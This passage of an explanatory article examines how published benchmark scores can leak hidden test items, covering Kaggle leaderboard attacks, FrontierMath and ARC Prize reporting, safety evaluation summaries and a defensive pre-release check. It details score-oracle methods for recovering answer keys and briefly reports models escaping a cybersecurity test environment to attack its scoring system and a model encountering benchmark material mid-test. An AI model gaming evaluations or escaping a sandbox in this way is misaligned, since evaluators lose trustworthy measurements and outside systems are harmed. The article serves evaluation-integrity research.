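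The number of problems can differ too. Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, again because of connection errors, so each percentage point is one problem instead of nearly three. Since November 2025, Epoch has also accepted runs in which up to 2% of the problems fail to produce a result. For Tiers 1–3, that could leave as few as 285 scored problems, so a reader who assumes 290 might miscalculate how many were solved.

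Epoch discloses all these details, which makes its reports unusually easy to reverse-engineer correctly. When an evaluator publishes only a percentage, the reader has to guess how many runs it did, how it treated errors and sometimes which items it used. The reader may still find a count that fits the percentage, but can't be sure it is the right one.

### What Epoch meant to publish

Epoch published most of this information on purpose. It separates the held-out problems from the rest so that readers can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems OpenAI has, which they couldn't do from overall scores alone. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 50% of the held-out ones, which Epoch took as "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the held-out problems, although Epoch notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

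The changelog is similarly useful, because without it someone comparing scores from before and after 23 January could mistake a repaired grader for a better model. Epoch named the models that solved the repaired problems, so a reader who works out those outcomes has not uncovered anything Epoch kept private.

Some of the other results, such as the older problem that GPT-5 Pro failed twice, go slightly beyond what Epoch spelled out, but they are all item outcomes. They don't reveal the text of any problem, because different questions could produce the same pattern of passes and failures. They don't reveal the answer key either. Epoch's January changelog does print the answer to a misworded problem, but that problem was a public sample.

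Neither Epoch's posts and changelogs nor OpenAI's announcements record anyone using subtraction to attack the benchmark. A reader would gain little from trying, because knowing that a model failed an unidentified mathematics problem doesn't help anyone train a model on that problem.

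## What more can someone learn who submits answers and sees the scores?

Unlike a reader, a submitter chooses which answers get scored and therefore which equations the scores provide, much as a user of an online census table builder chooses which tables to request. The scores can reveal the answer key, which subtraction could not reveal from the FrontierMath reports.

Researchers developed most of these attacks against machine-learning contests, such as those on the website Kaggle. In a typical contest, the organisers publish the test items, such as a set of medical images, and the main thing they keep secret is the key, the list of correct labels. Contestants upload their answers, see their score on a leaderboard and can try again later.

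### Changing one answer

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes/no items, and the organisers report the exact number of correct answers. A contestant answers "yes" to everything and gets 2,100 right. The contestant then changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. If the score rises to 2,101, the correct answer is "no", and if it falls to 2,099, the correct answer is "yes". The result is certain unless the organisers have deliberately altered some answers in the key. The contestant can repeat this for all but the last item, whose answer follows from the first score because that score is the total number of "yes" answers in the key. The whole key therefore takes 4,000 submissions to recover.

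The same trick can reveal which items count toward a public score. Kaggle computes its public leaderboard from only part of the test. If changing a yes/no answer leaves the exact score unchanged, that item isn't in that part.

A contestant can use fewer submissions by changing several answers at once. If the rules allow blanks and count them as wrong, three submissions are enough to work out the answers to four items.

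| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First submission | Yes | Yes | Blank | Yes | 2 |
| Second submission | Yes | Blank | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Third submission | Blank | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The scores add up to 5. Items 1, 2 and 3 each appear in two submissions, so they contribute an even number to that sum. Item 4 appears in all three, so its key must be "yes" for the sum to be odd. Without item 4, the scores are 1, 1 and 0. Because the third score is 0, items 2 and 3 are both "no", so item 1 must be "yes".

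Even the best strategy needs at least 335 submissions to identify the answer key for 4,000 items, because each score can take only 4,001 values and there are 2^4000 possible keys.

### A majority vote of random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that beats chance with fewer submissions and still works when the scores are slightly wrong. The contestant submits many sets of random yes/no answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. The contestant then gives each item the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

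Reversing every answer in a set that scored 49% produces one that scores 51%, so discarding the low-scoring sets wastes information. The following calculation reverses their answers instead.

Let n be the number of scored items, here 4,000, and let k be the number of random submissions, here 400. A random set of answers gets 2,000 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2, or about 32. After the contestant reverses the answers in every set that scored below 2,000, the average score is about 2,025, because a normally distributed number lies 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average. Each set therefore has a 50.63% chance of being right about any given item.

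This tiny advantage adds up over 400 votes. On average, 202.5 of the votes for an item are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right unless that number falls below 200, which is only a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, and the contestant gets about 2,400 items right without looking at any of them.

In general, the accuracy is about Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the contestant discards the low-scoring sets, only about 200 votes remain and the accuracy is 57%. The table compares the version that reverses the low-scoring sets with a method that changes one answer at a time and guesses the items not yet tested.

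| Submissions | Majority vote | One change at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 51% |
| 400 | 60% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 62% |
| 4,000 | 79% | 100% |

Choosing the best of 400 random sets of answers would give only about 52%. The vote does much better because it uses information from every score.

The contestant learns nothing about other items this way. In a simulation, Blum and Hardt used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The attack raised the leaderboard score, but the final answers were still right for only about half of the other 8,000.

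Rounding the scores gives little protection. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, enough to show a single changed answer on any test with fewer than 100,000 items. Blum and Hardt prove that the majority vote gains something even if each score is off by as much as 1/√n. On a 4,000-item test, that error is 1.6 percentage points, or 63 items. The same threshold of √n items appears in Dinur and Nissim's result on noisy counts.

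### Reporting only real improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best score so far is 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% leaves the displayed score at 70%. One that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%, because the Ladder also rounds new scores to the nearest step.

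A contestant who changes one answer out of 4,000 therefore normally learns nothing. Random guessing also stops working, because each success raises the score that the next random set of answers must beat. With a step of one point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the contestant makes.

For a suitable step, the displayed score is very likely to be close to the true accuracy of the contestant's best submission, meaning its accuracy on fresh items of the same kind. The error is at most of the order of

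(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Ignoring the constant factor, this is 0.15 for 4,000 items and 400 submissions, or 15 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee for a test of this size. But it grows very slowly, reaching only 0.17 for 400,000 submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √(k/n), so a thousand times as many submissions could make it about 30 times larger, up to the maximum possible error. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

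The Ladder hides small improvements, which could frustrate honest contestants. To see how much this matters, Blum and Hardt took 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and rescored them with a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant.

The protection weakens if a contestant opens several accounts, each with its own Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest using one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

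### Scores that reveal more than accuracy

Many contests ask for probabilities instead of plain answers and score them by log-loss. The organisers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the contestant gave to each correct answer, then average over all items. A contestant can give every item a different probability, chosen so that each possible answer key produces a recognisably different score.

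Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. The test had 512 images, each in one of three categories, and contestants could submit five times a day. Whitehill worked on up to six images at a time. He submitted carefully chosen probabilities for those images and a probability of one third for each category on the images he had not yet reached. Six images have 729 possible answer keys, and he could tell from the score which was correct.

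After 98 submissions, which would take 20 days at five a day, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a perfect score. He ranked fourth out of 848 without training a program to read the images. But the organisers based the final ranking on a larger test, in which these images made up a quarter, and he fell to 225th.

A single log-loss score can in principle reveal a whole answer key. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a score of unlimited precision. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five yes/no items, each paired with one of the first five primes, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. For the item paired with prime p, the contestant gives "yes" a probability of p/(p + 1), so the five probabilities are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12.

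The product of the probabilities given to the correct answers is a fraction whose denominator, before any cancelling, is always 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. Its numerator is the product of the primes for the "yes" items. Suppose the organisers report a log-loss of 0.747. The contestant calculates e^(−5 × 0.747) × 6,912 and gets 165. The only way to get 165 by multiplying primes is 3 × 5 × 11, so items 2, 3 and 5 are "yes" and the other two are "no".

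In practice, scores have limited precision. A score with 15 significant digits can take at most 10^15 values, which is enough to distinguish every possible answer key for a test with 49 yes/no items, but not for one with 50. A contestant facing a longer test has to divide it into batches, as Whitehill did.

Noise doesn't necessarily stop these attacks. A contestant who knows that the reported score is off by at most τ can still recover the keys by choosing probabilities that place the possible scores more than 2τ apart. Suppose three "yes" keys would add 2, 4 and 8 to a score, and the noise is at most 0.5. A reported 9.6 must then mean 10, so only the first and third keys are "yes". *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to squared error and many other scoring rules, and shows how to build the chosen probabilities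 into an ordinary-looking neural network for contests that accept only models. However, the wide spacing requires extreme probabilities and precise arithmetic, and some of the attacks take an impractical amount of computing on large tests.

Another common score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" item. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example in which a contestant assigns four items probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and gets an AUC of 0.75. The only answer key that gives this score is yes, no, yes, no. On a larger test, a high AUC can reveal the answers to the items with the lowest and highest probabilities. If a contestant knows that a test has 55 "yes" and 45 "no" items and scores 0.985, the 7 items with the lowest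 probabilities must be "no" and the 17 with the highest must be "yes". But the number of keys that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test, so a single score can't reveal every answer on a large one.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 tasks

The ARC Prize shows how repeated scoring can become a concern even when nobody is attacking the test. It's a contest based on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each task gives a few example pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

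The first version's 100 private tasks stayed the same from 2019 and were used in four contests. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimate in *ARC Prize 2024* that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them. They saw a significant risk of overfitting, because each score could reveal "a tiny but non-zero amount of information" about the hidden tasks. The announcement by ARC Prize (2024) described only "some risk". Neither source identifies an entry that exploited it.

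Part of the risk comes from keeping the best of several scores. If a program has a true success rate of 50%, its score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A team that tries 20 equally good versions and keeps the best would gain about 9 points by luck if the versions' results were independent. Real versions of one program tend to solve the same tasks, so the gain would be smaller.

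Contestants in the ARC Prize never see the private tasks. They submit a program, which runs without internet access, and get back a score. They can't change the answer to a chosen task by hand, but their program reads the tasks while it runs. In principle, the program could leak information about them through the score.

Suppose a program can solve 30 of the tasks. It could deliberately answer some of them wrongly so that its score depends on the colours in one hidden grid. This can reveal the grid only because the program that reads it also controls the score. With scores from 0 to 30 correct answers, each submission would distinguish 31 possibilities. A three-by-three grid with ten colours has a billion possible patterns, so seven submissions could reveal it. The largest grids, with 30 rows and 30 columns, could take about 600.

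ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses 120 semi-private tasks for the live leaderboard and a separate 120 private tasks for the final ranking. A contestant's program runs on both sets at once, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), which could give only its semi-private score because private scores were not yet available. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) counts 15,154 entries in the first contest with this design. Teams could still overfit to the semi-private tasks, but that wouldn't help them on the private ones.

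The semi-private tasks can also leak because ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models, which means sending them to the developers' servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires every developer to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Models usually have an advantage on public tasks because developers can train on them, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. This comparison can detect only large leaks, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points between two sets of 120 tasks for a model with a true success rate of 50%. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this chance gap.

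ARC Prize's more recent evidence of overfitting comes mainly from a model's reasoning rather than from scores. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours as ARC tasks do, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data probably contained many ARC tasks, and that a model can do well on hidden tasks by training on enough similar ones. Keeping the hidden tasks secret doesn't prevent this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore replaced the puzzles with interactive games and made the 110 hidden games different from the 25 public ones.

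### Why these attacks are harder on current tests

The majority vote depends on random guesses being right half the time. On a FrontierMath problem, where the answer may be a large number, a random guess is almost never right, so every random submission scores about zero and the attacker learns nothing from the votes. Multiple-choice items also offer some protection. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that adding answer options makes the attack harder, by more than the extra information in each answer key would suggest.

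This protection weakens as models improve. If two good models disagree about a problem and one of them is probably right, the submitter has only two answers to test, so the item is almost a yes/no question again. A submitter with one candidate answer can still check it by adding it to a submission and seeing whether the score rises.

Limiting attempts slows an attack but doesn't make individual scores less informative. At five submissions a day, submitting the 400 random sets would take 80 days. Releasing the scores in batches would add little protection, because a submitter can plan all the random sets in advance. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), which works out how much overfitting is possible, notes that adapting each submission to earlier scores makes a negligible difference.

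Such limits also work only if each contestant has a single account. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organisers of a dental imaging contest, who found several accounts with identical scores on many test cases. The organisers suspected that one group ran them and removed the duplicates.

A stricter option is the one-off "sealed exam" that Cioppa and colleagues recommend. Contestants hand over their finished systems before anyone outside sees the tasks, and an independent party runs each system once and then publishes everything. Contestants can't use the score to improve an answer, and the organisers don't reuse the tasks for a later ranking. The disadvantage is that the organisers have to write a new test each time.

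### Testing many versions of one model

AI developers rarely submit random answers, but they test many versions of a model. If the scores influence which version they release or what they build next, they have learned something about the test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the current one for development instead of testing.

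As with the ARC Prize entries, the best score among several versions is probably partly luck. The developer learns which version scored best, but nothing about the answer key for any particular task.

ARC Prize tries to limit this kind of feedback. Under its policy, its tests are "not a development tool" and developers shouldn't expect repeated rounds of testing. However, ARC Prize often tests the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, so one release can still produce several scores on the same tasks.

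The risk is greater if the developer also keeps the prompts and its models' answers. Suppose two versions of a model give the same answers to every item in a multiple-choice test except one. If one version scores a point higher, its answer to that item must be correct. The developer then has both the item's text and its key, without having chosen any answers by hand. An agreement not to retain data is meant to prevent this, since the scores alone don't show where the two versions disagreed. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy protection for AI agents that operate computer screens, rules out testing a model on its private items without an adequate guarantee that the provider won't retain the data or will restrict its use.

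## Which census assumptions fail for safety evaluation summaries?

A safety evaluation summary looks like a small census table. It gives a total for each category, with items in place of people and outcomes in place of their census answers. But the attacks that reconstructed records for whole populations relied on several census features that a typical safety report lacks.

| Assumption behind the census attacks | Census tables | Safety evaluation summaries |
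|---|---|---|
| The tables count the secret itself | True of age, ethnicity and other answers | True of item outcomes, false of item text and answer keys |
| All tables describe the same unknowns | One population on one day | Each new model or rerun adds new outcomes |
| There are more counts than records | About 25 counts per person in a 1991 enumeration district | Often one to a dozen totals per model, for dozens or thousands of items |
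| Readers know who is in each group | Published boundaries and categories | Category names, but rarely a list of the items in each |
| The office designed the noise | Small, independent and zero on average | Errors from random outputs, graders and software, often of unknown size |
| Readers can put a name to a record | Neighbours know each other | Items are anonymous unless the reader already has their text |

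### How much text an outcome can hold

A census office needs each person's marital status to count married people, so it calculates the table directly from the secret information. An evaluator uses an item's text to get and grade the model's response, but can then calculate every total in the report without looking at the text again.

This limits what the totals can reveal. Let T be the text of n items, R the table of their outcomes over m runs, and P the published report. If the evaluator computes P from R alone, then

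I(T; P) ≤ I(T; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ m × n bits.

Here I(T; P) is the amount of information the report gives about the text, and H(R) is the average number of bits needed to record the outcomes. The first step follows from the data processing inequality, which means that no calculation on the outcomes can add information about the text. The last step holds because each pass or fail takes at most one bit.

The pass/fail results for one model on 40 tasks contain at most 40 bits of information, enough to store five characters of plain text. The overall score alone can take only 41 values, so it contains at most about 5.4 bits. A 1,000-character task description needs roughly 1,000 bits, even with very good compression. Testing 100 models would raise the limit to 4,000 bits, but most of those bits would describe the models, since different tasks of similar difficulty can produce the same passes and failures.

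The limit applies only to figures computed from outcomes. Category names, sample items and comments can describe a task directly, as Epoch's remarks about FrontierMath problems did. Outcomes can also encode the text of items if a person or program that can read them controls which ones a model passes, as a contestant's program could in the ARC Prize. One bit can be enough for a reader who already has the text of an item to confirm a guess that it is in the test.

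Answer keys have the same protection against readers. A pass reveals the correct answer only to someone who knows what the model answered.

### New models bring new unknowns

All the tables from one census describe the same answers, so each new table adds an equation without adding unknowns. A report on a new model adds an equation too, but it also adds unknowns, because the model has its own outcome on each task. Ten models tested on 40 tasks have 400 outcomes and ten overall scores, and an eleventh model adds 40 outcomes but only one score.

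To work out all 40 outcomes for a single model, a reader would normally need at least eight different totals, because seven totals with 41 possible values each have too few combinations to distinguish the roughly one trillion possible rows. The reader would also need to know which tasks each total covers. Totals from another run don't help, because its outcomes may differ.

A safety evaluation summary can provide very few equations, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, three of the company's models scored 54.8%, 50.3% and 62.8% on a test of whether they could substitute for its researchers. If these are single runs with pass or fail grading, the smallest test that fits all three scores has 199 tasks, with 109, 100 and 125 passes. The scores would then give three equations for 597 unknown outcomes. Larger tests could also produce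 these scores, as could averages over repeated runs of a smaller test.

Scores for other models can still improve a guess about whether a model passed a task. If nine of ten models passed, a stronger eleventh model probably passed too. Figures that combine several models, such as the number of FrontierMath problems that at least one model has solved, also link the rows for different models.

### Errors that nobody designed

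An office that barnardises its tables chooses how much error to add, but evaluators have little control over most of the error in their results. In *AILUMINATE*, which describes a large safety benchmark for chatbots, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) list three main sources of error: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the automatic grader, and random variation in a model's responses. They consider the grader the largest source. They designed it to miss as few dangerous responses as possible, so it often flags harmless ones.

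Suppose a model gives 20 dangerous responses to 1,000 prompts, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 3% of the other 980. The published count will be about 49. Averaging many runs would remove random variation but still give about 49, whereas the average of many barnardised copies of a count approaches the true value.

Grading errors also enter before the evaluator computes any totals, as record swapping does in a census. Totals from the same run contain the same errors for the items they share, so those errors cancel when a reader subtracts one total from another. The reader gets the exact recorded outcome, although the grader may have misjudged the response.

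Comparing separate runs is less reliable. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a score depends on the model, the test software, and how much effort the evaluator put into getting good results from the model. In their audit of 41 evaluation documents, only 13% reported this effort, although the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

Subtraction works again when an evaluator explains what changed. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had come across material about BrowseComp, a test of web research, while taking it. The company reran the affected problems with a filter on search results and lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to notes titled *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the number of passes fell by a net three, from 1,099 to 1,096. The reader can't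 tell from these scores which questions' results changed.

### What outcomes still give away

Outcomes reveal how hard an item is. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability a and each item a difficulty d. In its simplest form, the chance of a pass is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time, and a model 2 units better passes it 88% of the time. If weak models fail an item and strong ones pass it, its difficulty lies between their abilities. The same method works on whole benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on an index that combines many benchmark scores, describes an internal version at Anthropic that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. The internal version puts models and benchmarks on one scale using only their results.

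Totals by category also show where a model is weak. Developers need this information to fix the weakness, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can read the same table and start with the category with the worst result, without knowing any of the test items.

Membership in the held-out test is harder to infer. Suppose a reader has isolated one hidden item and knows which of 20 models passed it. The reader also has 12,000 public items that might include it, and can run the same 20 models on all of them. The 20 models can produce about a million patterns of passes and failures. If each model independently has an even chance of passing each item, there is only about a 1% chance that any wrong candidate matches the hidden item's pattern. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have carried out such an attack on a held-out test.

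But models don't always give the same result on the same item. If each gives the same outcome as before 90% of the time, the right item will match on all 20 models only 12% of the time. Allowing up to four mismatches raises this to 96%, but about 71 wrong candidates would then match too. With 40 models and up to eight mismatches, the reader would keep the right item 98% of the time and expect about one wrong candidate.

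Real outcomes are much less distinctive than this. Strong models tend to pass whatever weaker ones pass, and if they always did, 40 models could produce only 41 patterns. An item would stand out only if its results were odd, such as a pass by a weak model where most strong ones failed. The reader would also need an evaluator to reveal dozens of models' outcomes on one item, and a table with one total per category reveals far less.

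### AILuminate's 12,000 prompts

Ghosh and colleagues describe AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tests how chatbots respond to requests for dangerous or otherwise undesirable content in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes and self-harm. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons publishes one overall grade and one for each hazard, on a five-grade scale.

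Most grades are relative to a reference system. "Good", for example, means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference. If the reference gives 50 violating responses to the 1,000 prompts for a hazard, a "Good" system could have given from 26 to 74. Thirteen grades with five possible values each hold at most about 30 bits of information, while the outcomes behind them could hold 12,000 bits. Changing one prompt will almost never change a grade.

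An "Excellent" rating reveals more, because the system may give violating responses to at most 0.1% of prompts. For one hazard, with 1,000 prompts, a reader would know that the system handled at least 999 safely. No system came close to this standard when Ghosh and colleagues wrote.

The benchmark also has public prompts, but its documentation is inconsistent about where they come from. Ghosh and colleagues say the public prompts are 10% of a practice set of another 12,000 prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* calls the public Demo set a 10% random sample of the official test, which would make 1,200 of the supposedly hidden prompts available to anyone. That description is probably a mistake, since the same page lists the official prompts as confidential and the Demo prompts as openly licensed. The documentation of PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, also describes the Demo set as 10% of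 the "training" dataset, which presumably means the practice set.

The practice set reveals far more about the hidden prompts than the grades do. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, and its suppliers could write several prompts as variants of one original idea. A developer can ask for the full practice set and see the style, topics and disguises that the official test uses. The developer can also predict the official result. If a system gives violating responses to 5% of such prompts, its violation rates on the two sets will typically differ by only about 0.3 percentage points.

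MLCommons instead hides the names of the models in its draft benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. As with anonymous census records, an outsider could then try to match names to results. The benchmark focuses on models anyone can download, so if a report gives enough detail about each anonymous model, the outsider could run the likely candidates on public prompts and look for similar results.

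### If a reader knows one dangerous task was passed

Tests of dangerous capabilities can be tiny by comparison. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document Anthropic published about the model's tests and risks. According to the paper, the card reports that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a person more than 40 hours. That score leaves only three possibilities for which task the model failed. If a later model passed all three, its score would reveal every outcome without any subtraction.

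Disclosing whether a model passed a task does little harm on its own, but a narrow category name can describe the task almost completely. If a report had a category for one step in making a toxin, with a single task in it, a reader would learn from the score whether the model could perform that step under the evaluator's conditions.

Someone with access to the model could find this out by asking it, so the report would only save them time. The evaluator may also have tested a version without the usual safeguards, and the public version might refuse. The knowledge is more valuable when the model is unreleased or is the first to pass. A hostile government could learn from it that a difficult step can now be automated, or that a particular company's model is worth stealing.

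Results on safeguards carry a more direct risk. In AILuminate, a violating response means that the model gave help it should have refused. A reader who could link that outcome to a particular prompt would have a request that gets past the model's safeguards, at least until the developer fixes them. This could harm people who have no connection to the test, whereas a census disclosure harms the person in the table.

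### Two reports on the same data

Two organisations can describe the same results and leave out different parts. Suppose a company reports that its model passed 31 of 40 tasks. An outside evaluator, using the same results, omits three tasks that the company considers sensitive and reports that the model passed 28 of 37. Subtracting the second report from the first shows that the model passed all three omitted tasks. The subtraction isolates the sensitive results because the evaluator omitted only the sensitive tasks.

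In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some of what METR had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

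The other document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the public version of the August report but had also read the private one. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. Readers of both documents therefore have a much more precise figure than the August report gave.

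Anthropic could have redacted the number, so this wasn't a successful attack. The company controlled what both organisations published about its private data, so it could check one text against the other. Two evaluators with separate agreements might not have that protection. The redacted figures concerned the company's rate of progress, and neither document lets readers recover hidden test items.

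The amount of redaction varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covered another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

An earlier review came closer to a classic disclosure. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response in a survey about model use as negative. Anyone who compares Anthropic's account with METR's learns that one respondent left that question blank. A colleague who knew that everyone else had answered could work out who that respondent was.

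Individual items are much harder to recover from the most common summaries. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. An index computed from that many scores gives the reader one equation with 212 unknowns, each of which is itself a total over many items.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but they must describe the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

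Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a detailed report to the EU's AI Office. They also publish a summary when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive material from it. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires developers to publish test items or results for individual items. But both can lead to a series of overlapping summaries, because developers may reuse the same tests on each new model.

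### Easier ways to get the text

Hidden test items are easier to get from the servers that receive them than by comparing published tables. For an official AILuminate test, the model must run on a hosting service or behind an API, an interface that lets other software send it prompts. MLCommons therefore sends all 12,000 prompts in full to somebody else's servers, but publishes only 13 grades. METR likewise tested Mythos 5.1 through an API that Anthropic provided.

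Test items also end up in training data. In the November 2026 measurements in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 158 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, 80.1% of those in the mathematics test GSM8K and 34.6% of those in the science test GPQA-Main. A question counted only if the model also wrote out the reference answer and any options. A published HumanEval score reveals much less, because it gives only the number of problems solved, which has 165 possible values.

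These tests were already public, so the figures don't show that anyone leaked a held-out set. The same researchers also looked for rules that appear only in a task's hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 and 6 of 66. The automatic judge that identified these cases may have made some mistakes, but the difference between the models is large.

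Developers can accidentally contaminate their own tests. Anthropic had a Claude model check a draft of the August risk report against internal records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude found that a mechanism for keeping data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

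An AI agent can leak a test while taking it. During the BrowseComp tests, some commercial websites turned agents' search queries into permanent web addresses, leaving traces of the questions for later agents to find. Angulo and colleagues describe a more extreme case from July 2026, when models escaped the isolated environment for a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they had been attacking the scoring system.

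A model can also gain an unfair advantage on a hidden item that nobody has leaked. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways contamination can raise a score, and keeping items private prevents only the direct one, where the items themselves enter the training data. For example, if an evaluator bases a private genetics question on a published case report, a model may have learned the answer from that report.

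## How can an evaluator publish useful results and keep items held out?

The easiest defence against subtraction is to check each new total against all earlier ones before publishing it. Comparing hundreds of census tables in pairs and threes soon becomes unmanageable, but an evaluator with a few dozen tasks can check every combination at once.

### A check before each release

1. List the tasks behind every total already published from a run, and add the proposed total to the list.
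2. Put two tasks in the same block if every total on the list covers either both of them or neither.
3. Withhold the proposed total if any block has fewer than a minimum number of tasks, such as five.
4. Count the model's passes in each block. If it passed all or none of the tasks in a block, a reader may be able to tell how it did on each one.

The check works because every total is a sum over whole blocks. Even with all the totals and a solver, a reader can learn at most the number of passes in each block. That number doesn't reveal the outcome on any single item unless the model passed all or none of the items in the block.

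This example applies the check to an invented suite of 48 tasks. There are four categories of 12, each with six long and six short tasks. The evaluator has already published the overall total and the four category totals, and considers these additions in order.

| Proposed addition | Smallest block | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for long tasks, by category | 6 | Publish |
| Overall total without three sensitive long tasks | 3 | Withhold |
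| Totals for tasks that need software tools, by category (three long and three short in each) | 3 | Withhold |
| Overall total without one faulty task | 1 | Withhold |

Totals for tool tasks can reveal individual outcomes when combined with totals for long tasks, even though each tool total covers six tasks and leaves six others in its category. Suppose that in one category the model passed four of the six long tasks and one of the six tool tasks. Only three of the long tasks need no tools, so at least one of the four passes was on a long task that needs them. That was the model's only pass on a tool task, so it passed all three long tasks that need no tools and failed all three short tasks that need them. A reader who knows which tasks are in each group can recover these six outcomes, although no published total was zero or the maximum.

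The faulty task is harder to deal with. The evaluator could keep the old total with a note and drop the task for later models, but the old score would still contain a small error. It could instead retire the whole block of six, but that would waste five good tasks. Either way, readers would not get the kind of detailed correction that Epoch publishes for FrontierMath.

A minimum block size gives little protection when a model passes nearly everything. If it has a 90% chance of passing each task, it will pass all six tasks in a block 53% of the time. Withholding only the blocks it passes completely doesn't solve this, because the gaps would show which blocks those are. The check also misses figures that aren't sums over one run, such as the number of problems that at least one model has solved. And it fails if another organisation publishes totals from the same results without using the same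 list.

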